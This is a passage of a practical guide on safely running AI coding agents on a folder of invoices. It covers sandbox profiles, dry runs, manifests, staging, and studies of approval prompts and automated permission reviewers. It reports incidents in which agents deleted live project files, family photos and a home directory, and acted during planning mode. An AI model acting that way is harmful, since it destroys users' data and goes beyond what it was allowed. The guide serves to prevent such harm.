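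People who find a sandbox too restrictive often turn it off. OpenAI acknowledges that users switch to full access because they are tired of waiting for permission to run ordinary scripts or network requests. The user who lost about 240 GB in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* was one of them. A narrow exception, such as write access to one more folder, would have been safer, and both Codex and Claude Code allow this.

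Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system that lets the user refine the access rules while the agent works, so that the rules don't all have to be set in advance. It also holds changes back for review. For the invoices, the owner can write a complete set of rules from the start because they know which files the job needs.

### A permission plan for the invoices

The plan uses Codex on a Mac as its example, but most of it works with other agents.

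1. Create a second user account on the computer, without administrator rights, and run the agent there. Don't sign in to the firm's email or cloud storage from this account.
2. Create a folder called `invoice-job` that both accounts can open. Put a copy of the 1,200 PDFs in a subfolder called `originals`, and give the agent's account permission to read them but not to change them. Count the files and open a few, in case some are only placeholders for files in the cloud.
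3. Add an empty subfolder called `output`, and let the agent's account write there.
4. Turn off network access for commands, web search, and any connections to other apps.
5. Start the agent in `invoice-job` with rules that match this arrangement.

Codex accepts such rules as a permission profile, a named set of limits in its settings file. A profile for this job could look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "invoices"
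approval_policy = "never"
web_search = "disabled"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.invoices.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"output" = "write"

[permissions.invoices.network]
enabled = false
```

The line with `:root` blocks the whole disk, and `:minimal` reopens the system files that ordinary programs need to run. In the next part, the dot stands for `invoice-job`, which the agent may read but not change, except for `output`. With the approval policy set to `never`, the agent can't ask to cross these limits, so nobody can widen them with a hasty click. OpenAI still describes profiles as a beta feature and warns that they don't work with Codex's older sandbox settings, so the owner should remove those first.

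The agent can no longer rename anything in `originals`, because renaming a file counts as changing it. Instead, it copies `scan_0417.pdf` to `output/Hartmann/2026-03-14_Hartmann_2291.pdf`. It can put suspected duplicates in `output/duplicates`. If the result is a mess, the owner can delete the contents of `output` and start again.

It is worth testing the limits before the job. Codex can run a single command inside its sandbox, without involving the model:

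`codex sandbox macos --permissions-profile invoices touch originals/test.txt`

The owner should test the limits from the agent's account, in the `invoice-job` folder. The command `touch output/test.txt`, which creates an empty file, should succeed. The same command should fail for a file anywhere the agent isn't allowed to write, and an attempt to list the owner's Documents folder should also fail. These tests are more reliable than the absence of an error message. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime starts even if the usual settings file is missing, so a normal start doesn't prove that the user's settings are in force.

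The separate account still limits the agent if somebody turns on full access, because the operating system, rather than the harness, applies the account's rights to the built-in tools, the app itself and every command. A repeat of the `$HOME` mistake in full-access mode would then delete the home folder of the agent's account, which contains little of value. The owner's documents would be safe as long as that account couldn't change them.

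With Claude Code, the owner needs to set the same limits for shell commands and for the built-in file tools, or put the whole program in a container. They should also turn off the two exceptions that let commands run without the sandbox. With Cowork, they should connect only a folder of copied invoices, since the agent can change anything in a connected folder.

### Which losses remain possible?

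The agent can still damage everything in `output`. If the two Hartmann invoices get the same name again, the sorted set will be one file short, but the firm will still have both scans in `originals`. Before the next step starts, the owner should move any results that a person has already checked to somewhere the agent can't write.

The spreadsheet can still contain wrong amounts, missing rows or invented due dates, because the plan allows the agent to write to it. A hidden instruction in an invoice could also make the agent enter a false account number, even though the agent can't send anything out. If the owner puts `output` in a folder that syncs with a cloud drive, the sync program may copy the agent's mistakes to other computers, even with the agent's network access turned off.

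Files can also cause harm after they leave the sandbox. If the owner runs a script from their own account, or opens a spreadsheet there and allows its macros (small programs inside a document) to run, that code has the owner's full rights. Docker recommends reviewing files that an agent has changed before using them, as one would review a contribution from an untrusted stranger. For this job, the owner could accept only PDFs and a plain CSV file from `output` and delete everything else unopened.

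Sandboxes are software, so they can also have flaws. Zed points out that a single bug may be enough for a determined attacker, and Anthropic states that isolation reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate the risk. An agent making a mistake is much less likely to find such a gap than an attacker looking for one. Even so, the owner should keep one more copy of the invoices on a drive that is disconnected from the computer during the job.

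## Can a job be tried out before it touches the real files?

A sandbox limits where an agent can do damage, but the owner still doesn't know what the agent will do there. The owner can find out in four ways before the real files change.

| Method | What the owner learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in words | How the agent understands the request and means to proceed | Problems the model hasn't met yet, and departures from the plan |
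| A command's preview option | Which files that one command would change | Everything the agent's other commands do |
| Manifest | Every planned operation, with old and new path | Wrong dates or suppliers in the new names |
| Full run on staged files or a test copy | The finished result | Wrong values that nobody checks, and damage through links back to the originals |

### Plans in words

Several harnesses have a planning mode, in which the agent studies the files and outlines an approach before it changes anything. *I used Claude Code to organize 1,400 screenshots* describes a job that began this way. Claude Code proposed sorting the files with meaningful names first, then going through the rest in batches. It and the blogger agreed on a list of folders, and the blogger explained how to recognise each project's screenshots by their colours. No files had moved yet, so any misunderstandings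 were easy to correct.

A plan can only cover information the model has when it writes the plan. The job stopped with an error on the third batch of images because Claude can't read several images at once if any of them is too large, and about 500 of the screenshots were too large. The agent then had to make temporary, smaller copies, which the plan hadn't mentioned. Similarly, a plan for the invoices might be "rename each file by date, supplier and number", which wouldn't show that two Hartmann scans would get the same name.

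The agent may also act before the user has agreed to anything. Three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe this in Claude Code. In one, the agent forcibly closed running programs while planning mode was on, and in another it edited a file. A third user concluded that the mode was only an instruction in the prompt. These reports date from March 2026 or earlier, so Anthropic may have changed the mode since. Giving the agent read-only access while it plans is still safer.

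### Preview options

Some commands can list their effects without carrying them out. One is rsync, which copies and synchronises folders. The command `rsync -a --delete invoices/ backup/` makes the backup match the invoice folder, so it deletes every file in the backup that isn't in the invoice folder. If the invoice folder were empty, the command would empty the backup too.

Adding `--dry-run` to an rsync command turns it into a trial run that changes nothing. The rsync manual warns that `--delete` can be dangerous and recommends a trial run first. With `--itemize-changes`, the trial should print exactly the same list of changes as the real run. The manual calls any difference a bug, unless it results from deliberate trickery or a failed request to the operating system, which a full disk might cause.

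Other programs have similar options. `git clean` deletes files that git doesn't track, while `git clean -n` only lists them. On Windows, many PowerShell commands accept `-WhatIf`. These lists can make a deletion look smaller than it is, because if a command would remove a whole folder, git and PowerShell usually print one line with the folder's name, however many files it holds.

`mv` and `rm` have no preview option. In rsync and `git clean`, `-n` means a dry run, but in `mv` it means "don't replace existing files", so running `mv -n` as a preview will actually move files. The option is still useful for preventing overwrites, and would have kept the corrected Hartmann invoice from replacing the original.

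### Why the real run can differ from the preview

A preview goes out of date if a colleague adds or renames a scan after it is made. The software vendor Sysax therefore advises running the real rsync command promptly, from the same account and with the same options except the one for the dry run. Sysax also points out that, by default, rsync checks only a file's size and date to decide whether it has changed, so both the preview and the real run miss a damaged file if its size and date are still the same.

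An agent's commands can change between the preview and the real run. Suppose the owner asks for a list of new names, reads it and answers "go ahead". Unless a program applies that exact list, the model has to produce the names a second time. It might write `Hartmann_GmbH` in the commands where the list had `Hartmann`. In a long job, the harness may have dropped the list from the prompt by then.

Agents can also write scripts with their own dry-run option, but the option works only if the code respects it everywhere. This short Python script doesn't:

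```python
for old, new in planned_moves:
    print(old, "->", new)
    if not dry_run:
        shutil.move(old, new)
shutil.rmtree("temp")
```

In a dry run, the script prints the moves without making them, but it still deletes the `temp` folder because the last line doesn't depend on `dry_run`. Someone who reads only the printed list wouldn't notice. Running the preview in a read-only sandbox prevents this because the operating system would block the deletion and the script would stop with an error.

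A dry run can miss name clashes even when the code is correct. When the script previews moving the first Hartmann invoice, the target folder contains no file with the new name, so there seems to be no conflict. The same is true for the second invoice, because the preview hasn't moved the first. In the real run, the first move creates the file and the second overwrites it. To catch this, a program has to compare the planned names with each other as well as with the existing files.

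Even the exact text of a command can be misleading. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a Codex user describes a command that was meant to delete one temporary folder but apparently deleted the contents of the whole workspace. The command had passed through PowerShell and then the older Windows command prompt, and the user suspects that the folder's name got lost on the way, which left the workspace itself as the target.

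### A manifest for the invoices

With a manifest, the list that the owner checks is the same list that a program carries out, so the agent has no chance to improvise in between. For the invoices, the work could go like this:

1. A simple program lists the 1,200 PDFs, calculates a checksum for each and writes both into a table.
2. The model reads each PDF and adds the date, supplier and invoice number.
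3. The program builds the new path from these three values.
4. The program tests the whole table and reports any problems.
5. Once the owner has approved the table, the program copies the files.

A program that takes file names directly from the folder avoids some errors that occur when the model retypes them. On a Mac, for example, screenshot names can contain a special character before "AM" or "PM" that looks like a normal space, and commands that use a normal space there fail. The agent in *I used Claude Code to organize 1,400 screenshots* used an asterisk in its place, which works but can match more files than intended.

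Here are three lines of the manifest, with the checksums shortened:

| Old path | New path | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| `originals/scan_0416.pdf` | `output/Novak/2026-03-12_Novak_88107.pdf` | `5e1c07…` |
| `originals/scan_0417.pdf` | `output/Hartmann/2026-03-14_Hartmann_2291.pdf` | `9a41d2…` |
| `originals/scan_0893.pdf` | `output/Hartmann/2026-03-14_Hartmann_2291.pdf` | `c7d0be…` |

Both Hartmann invoices have the same new path, so `scan_0893.pdf` would overwrite `scan_0417.pdf`. Their checksums differ, so a person has to look at both. The owner could then add "corrected" to the later one's name. If the file names contained only the supplier and date, even two unrelated invoices Hartmann issued on the same day would clash.

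The program should run these tests before it copies anything:

- Every source file exists and still has the checksum in the table. If not, someone has moved or changed it since the model read it.
- Every PDF in the folder appears exactly once.
- No two new paths coincide. The comparison should ignore capital letters, because Macs and Windows computers normally treat `Hartmann` and `HARTMANN` as the same name.
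- No file already exists at any of the new paths.
- Every new path is inside `output`.

The last test is easy to get wrong. A path such as `output/../taxes/file.pdf` starts with the right folder, but the two dots lead back out of it. `output-old/file.pdf` also begins with "output" but is in a different folder. The program therefore has to follow any links and find each file's real location before it compares folders. It should also replace characters such as slashes in supplier names. Many Danish companies have "A/S" in their names, and the slash would create an extra folder.

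An agent can write this program, but the owner should test it with a few deliberately bad lines, such as a missing source file, a repeated target and a path containing "..". If the program accepts any of them, it isn't ready. It also shouldn't contain a delete function, because the job never needs one.

After copying, the program compares each new file's checksum with the one in the table. This check doesn't catch a wrong date or supplier in a file name, but sorting the table by supplier makes some of these mistakes easy to spot. If `Hartman` has one invoice and `Hartmann` has forty, the first is probably a misspelling.

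### Staging with YoloFS

A manifest works when someone can list every step in advance. That is hard for a job like converting several hundred old documents, where the agent may have to try different programs and fix failures. Staging suits such work better because the agent can experiment freely and the user decides afterwards whether to keep the result.

YoloFS, the experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built, works as follows:

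1. The agent runs a command. All the command's file requests go through YoloFS, which stands between the agent and the disk.
2. If the command changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy. If the command deletes or renames a file, YoloFS just makes a note of it. The agent sees the folder as if the changes were real, but the files on the disk stay the same.
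3. YoloFS records each change in a journal.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. The abandoned versions remain available, in case going back was the mistake.
5. If the command tries to open a file for which the rules require permission, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user. The user can decide once or set a rule for that path, which then applies to every program the agent runs. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.
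6. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself.

The permission step is necessary because staging can undo a change to a file but can't undo a read. If a command has read a password and sent it elsewhere, discarding the command's changes doesn't make the password secret again.

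For the Hartmann invoices, the review at the end should list 1,199 renamed files and one deleted file. Since no command asked for a deletion, the owner has good reason to look closer. But YoloFS takes snapshots after each command, not after each file. If the agent moves all 1,200 invoices with one script, it can't use a snapshot to go back to the state after the 600th move.

### How well did YoloFS work?

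Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. One command was supposed to check code for mistakes but deleted source files. Another was supposed to format code but also deleted documentation. The agent could read the whole script before running it in the easiest tasks, but had only a compiled program in the hardest ones. The researchers gave the agent no hint to look for damage.

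| Agent | What happened in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Undid the damage in 8 and accepted it in 3, where it remained staged |
| Claude Code | Did the damage in 10 and asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Copilot | Did the damage in 10 and asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9 and failed to run the command in 2 |

Codex asked for permission to run each command outside its sandbox. The researchers didn't count this as a success because the request showed the command but not its hidden effects, so a user could easily have approved it.

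With YoloFS, Claude Code usually recognised the damage as soon as it saw the list of changed files. When the code checker deleted two files, the agent reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool and restored the previous snapshot. Both versions of the test used the same model, so the improvement came from seeing the effects and being able to undo them.

In the three tasks where Claude Code accepted the damage, the changes looked like a normal part of the job. One script prepared a program for release by copying its source code to a new folder, then deleted the original folder. Claude Code noticed the deletion but assumed it was standard procedure. In the second task, an installation script replaced two settings files with default values, which the agent considered safe and expected. In the third, a tool for repairing settings reset two files, and the agent thought the new contents were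 repairs.

The agent could see from the list what had changed, but not what the user wanted to keep. An agent that mistook February's rent invoice for a duplicate of January's and deleted it would expect to see that deletion on the list, so it might not notice the mistake.

In all three cases, the user could still have discarded the changes. The experiment doesn't show how often people would do so, because no human reviewers took part. It also had only eleven tasks, designed by the people who built YoloFS. The largest project had only 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. Damage would be harder to spot in a list of changes to 1,200 invoices.

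A second test measured how much YoloFS interrupts people during ordinary work. Each of its 112 tasks involved a single operation, such as copying, moving or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Across 112 tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from about 100 to about 45. Most of the difference came from files inside the project folder, where Claude Code prompted the user 0.8 times per task without YoloFS and never with it. Codex required as few interactions without YoloFS, but its changes took effect immediately. The YoloFS count includes only permission requests, so the final review is extra work.

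YoloFS is free to download, but it runs only on Linux. The invoice plan already includes a simple form of staging that works on any computer. The agent leaves `originals` alone and puts its results in `output`, and the owner accepts the results by moving them to the firm's archive.

### The loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The project's software analysed historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The agent had completed most of its tasks successfully before it began rebuilding a test environment.

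*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account. The developer asked the agent to refresh the test environment, which was a mirror, or second copy, of the project. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

The mirror wasn't a complete copy. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. With just one junction, the arrangement would look like this:

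```
project\data\               the live files
mirror\data  ->  project\data\    a junction
```

The agent's script deleted the files in every folder it found in the mirror. It treated the junction `mirror\data` as an ordinary folder and deleted the files inside, which were the live files in `project\data`. According to the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions themselves in place. A correct script would have removed each junction without going inside.

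The script logged 55,550 deleted files. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The script had finished by the time the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read. I broke something."

The deletion also damaged the project's `.git` folder, where git stores earlier versions. Zhong and colleagues had warned that because this is an ordinary folder, an agent that can delete the project can delete its history too. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another computer. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer has since deleted the original post, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the deletion. The mechanism is plausible, though, because Claude Code had already deleted another user's personal folders through links.

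A trial that produced only a written plan probably wouldn't have prevented this, since "delete the old mirror and create a new one" sounds reasonable. A list of the files to delete could also have looked harmless, because the live files would have appeared under names beginning with `mirror\data`. The total of 55,550 would have been a warning only to someone who knew that the mirror itself held about 7,000 files.

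The manifest's folder test would have caught the mistake and rejected 48,218 lines, provided the program followed each link to the file's real location. Staging would have kept the deletions away from the real files until the developer had reviewed them. A sandbox with write access only to the mirror should have blocked the deletions too, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows.

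### What makes a test copy independent?

A test copy is independent if nothing that happens to it can change the originals. Junctions kept the mirror from being independent, but changes to a copy can also reach the originals in other ways.

On a Mac or Linux, `find test-copy -type l` lists the symbolic links in the folder `test-copy`. On Windows, `dir /AL /S` lists junctions and symbolic links. A folder of scanned invoices should contain none. Hard links are harder to notice because each is just a second name for the same stored contents. Some backup programs use them to save space. Deleting one name leaves the other intact, but a program that edits the contents directly changes the file under both names. `find test-copy -type f -links +1` lists files with more than one name.

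A script or spreadsheet in the copy may still contain the full path of the original folder. If a copied script begins with `cd /Users/anna/Invoices`, it will act on the original files wherever the copy is.

In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user describes using a folder called `00_DRAFTS` as a test area. The agent went up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. A test copy shouldn't be next to valuable files, because an agent that moves up one level by mistake can reach them.

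Cloud syncing can carry changes out of a test copy, just as it can from `output`. A copied program may still use the real database or send real emails.

The folder also matters because some commands are safe only on copies. The screenshot blogger's first command for shrinking images replaced each file with a smaller version. This was fine in the temporary folder, but in the main folder it would have permanently reduced the quality of the originals. The later instructions had the agent save the smaller versions under a separate path and described the originals as "the real files".

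It is safest to run the trial from the separate account in the invoice plan, which can't write to the originals. The agent then can't change them by following links or full paths in the copy. The owner can confirm that the contents of all 1,200 originals are unchanged by comparing their checksums from before and after the trial. If any differ, the owner needs the spare copy on the disconnected drive.

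A case from August 2026 shows how a safety test can go wrong without this separation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to clean up temporary files left by agents. Anthropic's model Claude Fable wrote the script and began reviewing its own work. The harness flagged the script as risky and switched to other models, ending with Opus 4.8, which ran a safety test of the deletion command. The test deleted 700 GB of his data, including a week's work. Testing the script was sensible, but the test should have run on a computer with no valuable files, or at least under an account that couldn't access them.

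### From 20 files to 1,200

Once the copy is safe to work on, the owner can start with 20 files, which should be as varied as possible. They might include a credit note, a handwritten delivery note, a poor scan, a multi-page invoice, a damaged PDF and a file that isn't an invoice. The owner compares every result with its PDF and corrects the instructions. The agent should then save the final instructions and any script it used, so that the next run doesn't depend on the agent's memory of the conversation.

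Next, the owner runs the job on about 100 randomly chosen invoices in a new session, using only the saved instructions and script. This shows whether the instructions work without the corrections the owner made along the way. If the results are good, the owner can process the remaining 1,080 in batches of perhaps 200.

Before each batch, it helps to decide what would stop the job. A missing file or a name clash should always stop it, and so should a sudden rise in files that the model can't identify. If the model marked 3% of the first 120 invoices "unknown" and 15% of the next batch, that batch probably contains a kind of document that the trial didn't include.

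A successful start doesn't prove much about rare errors. If 20 randomly chosen invoices are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. Problems that involve two files are even less likely to turn up. The chance that a random selection of 20 includes both Hartmann scans is

(20/1,200) × (19/1,199),

or about 1 in 3,800. Even with half of all the invoices, the chance is only 25%. The program should therefore check the new names for the whole folder before it copies the first file. The model can read the invoices in batches, but the test for clashes needs the complete list.

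The blogger with the 1,400 screenshots relaxed the controls after a good start. The blogger first checked the agent's descriptions in groups of six to eight images, then let it rename files for about an hour before switching off the approval prompts. The job ended well, but the blogger recommends switching off the prompts only for people who back up regularly. The blogger still deleted unwanted files personally, which was an important safeguard because the agent had put a property tax receipt among about 50 apparently worthless images in a folder called "To Review".

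If the model, the instructions or the script changes, the owner should go back to a batch of 20 files, because the earlier results apply only to the old setup. The model can change without the owner's involvement, as it did during Guillemot's safety test, so the program should record which model read each invoice.

Once the agent has worked through the complete copy and the checks are finished, the owner can keep the sorted copy as the new archive and store the original folder unchanged. Repeating the job on the originals is unnecessary and could produce different names or new mistakes.

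## Do approval steps catch dangerous actions?

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Davidov gave the agent permission to delete "temporary office files". It deleted a folder with more than 15,000 family photos from 15 years. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's explanation that its script "ran rm -rf on what it thought was a separate empty folder". The photos weren't in the trash, and iCloud had already synced the new file structure, according to dev.ua. Apple support told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photos back.

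Davidov had agreed to the purpose of clearing out temporary files, but the command's effect depended on what was in the folder. A question such as "Delete the folder `photos` with 15,000 files, without using the trash?" would probably have made anyone stop. The agent couldn't have generated that question because it had misidentified the folder as empty. When a model's action is based on a mistake, its description of the action contains the same mistake, so the harness would have had to count the files itself.

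Anthropic now says that Cowork asks for explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file, except when the agent operates the screen directly. How much these requests help depends on whether people read them and whether they contain enough information for people to decide.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

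Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands. The testers refused 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

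Testers also did worse as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is usually called approval fatigue. People who have approved dozens of harmless commands stop reading new ones.

### What people do outside the experiment

Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would still approve 99.9%.

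The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of the difference is probably that people reject plans because they want the work done another way, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command. Still, the rejection rate for plans shows that users read some approval requests. Plans come up rarely and concern the user's own aims, whereas commands come up constantly and may be in a language the user can't read. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected was a complaint that approval prompts in the Claude desktop app's code mode had no option to explain the command, which encouraged people to approve commands without understanding them.

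Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written at least one rule letting certain shell commands run without a prompt. These rules often cover every command that starts with `python`, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same habit among a sizeable minority of its own staff.

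### What can a test show when nothing is at stake?

The testers had none of their own files in the test environment, so some may have recognised the command as dangerous but approved it because it could only harm a practice project. The 13.6% is the share who refused, and the share who noticed the danger may be higher. People would probably refuse more often if the command threatened their own photos.

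The test was also easier than real life because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous. The move that overwrites the Hartmann invoice looks harmless, so even an attentive owner would probably approve it.

The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by low stakes, since testers had equally little to lose throughout. Fatigue may not be the only cause, though. People who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more prompts may have included more of these people from the start. Only randomly assigning testers to short or long sessions could separate these two explanations.

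Anthropic published the study to justify making its own product the default. The study doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that people handle a long series of technical prompts badly, but it doesn't show how likely the owner of the invoices is to notice a mistake in a short list of their own files.

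### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the reviewer in March as a research preview. By November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps in late October.

When the agent requests an action, this happens:

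1. The harness applies its permission rules, which may already settle the matter or require a question to the user.
2. Tools that only read run at once. So do the built-in tools when they edit files inside the project folder.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the reviewer. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first answer is to block, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it step by step. This second answer decides.
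5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which can contain hidden instructions from a web page or document. In Anthropic's tests on unwanted actions, the reviewer did worse when it had this extra text.

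The reviewer therefore doesn't know what the invoice PDFs contain. Suppose the owner asks the agent to remove duplicates, and the agent mistakes February's rent invoice for a copy of January's. The reviewer gets the owner's request and a command that removes one file, and the two seem to match.

Step 2 leaves another gap because it exempts edits inside the project folder from review. Anthropic exempts them because programmers can inspect them with version control, but a folder of scans normally has none. If the agent used the built-in Write tool to save a new `invoices.csv` over last year's file, the reviewer would never check the change.

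### How often is the reviewer wrong?

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had wanted. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%, but raised the share of unwanted actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Because the test included only 52 unwanted actions, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

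In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, is asking for tidier code changes and hasn't mentioned overwriting the shared history. Anthropic has since documented that a general request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't count as permission for a destructive step, but a request that names the exact step does. "Remove the duplicates" is somewhere in between, because the user asks for a deletion but leaves the agent to decide what a duplicate is.

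Anthropic acknowledged the 17% miss rate, calling the reviewer a clear improvement for people in bypass mode but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every action by hand. The safety company Apollo Research later tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic revised it in response, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The same article reports that no prompt injection attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode.

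Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm. A reversible change to local files scored 0, and deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

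This comparison covers real work, but it isn't an experiment. People had to opt in to auto mode at that time, and those who did may have had different jobs or more experience. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on how the safety systems chose which sessions to flag. If a blocked attempt was enough, for example, auto mode's total would include many harmless sessions, which would lower its percentage. Anthropic reports that the gap appeared at every level of severity, which makes a real benefit more likely, though its size remains uncertain.

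### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests, such as cleaning up old branches of a project or cancelling jobs on a server. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which targets it covered or how risky the action was. Claude Code's auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets.

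Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from edits to files in the project folder, which the reviewer never checked. These made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. When the usual command for deleting old build files wasn't available, the agents often edited the file that recorded them, and the miss rate for this kind of job reached 92.9%. Even among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

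The remaining difference comes mainly from the test cases. Anthropic used 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests that two sensible people might interpret differently. They write that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 requests with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35 (80%). The researchers found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier tool calls. In one example, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for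 a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't specify whose files to delete.

A reviewer cannot apply an unstated rule, though it could still block unclear actions. The three reviewers blocked permitted actions nearly as often as forbidden ones, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, such as whose files the agent could delete and from which project. The table compares the results for Claude Code with those of the earlier tests.

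| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Unwanted actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real unwanted actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, August: 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Ji and colleagues: ambiguous requests, checked actions only | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
| The same actions, with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

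Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three products ran the 128 tasks again, none proposed an action outside the stated scope. Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks in the right state, compared with 25% before. The sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete. An owner who writes such sentences will sometimes forget a limit, and the test didn't cover that case.

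A reviewer has to know both what the user allows and what the command would affect. When a range of models were given no stated limits, their average miss rate was 62% with the results of earlier tool calls and 58% without them. When the limits were stated, adding those results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%.

The request for the invoices could include these limits: "Use only the PDFs in `originals` and write only to `output`. Treat two files as duplicates only if their checksums match. Never delete, overwrite or send a file." The definition of a duplicate matters most because it replaces a judgement with a rule that both the agent and a reviewer can apply.

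### Auto-review in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer has a narrower task, mainly checking requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to use the network or change a file in another folder. It can read the results of earlier tool calls and run read-only checks. It interrupts the agent after refusing three requests in a row or ten of the last 50 it reviewed.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so a person had to answer three questions instead of 720. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples of agents going too far.

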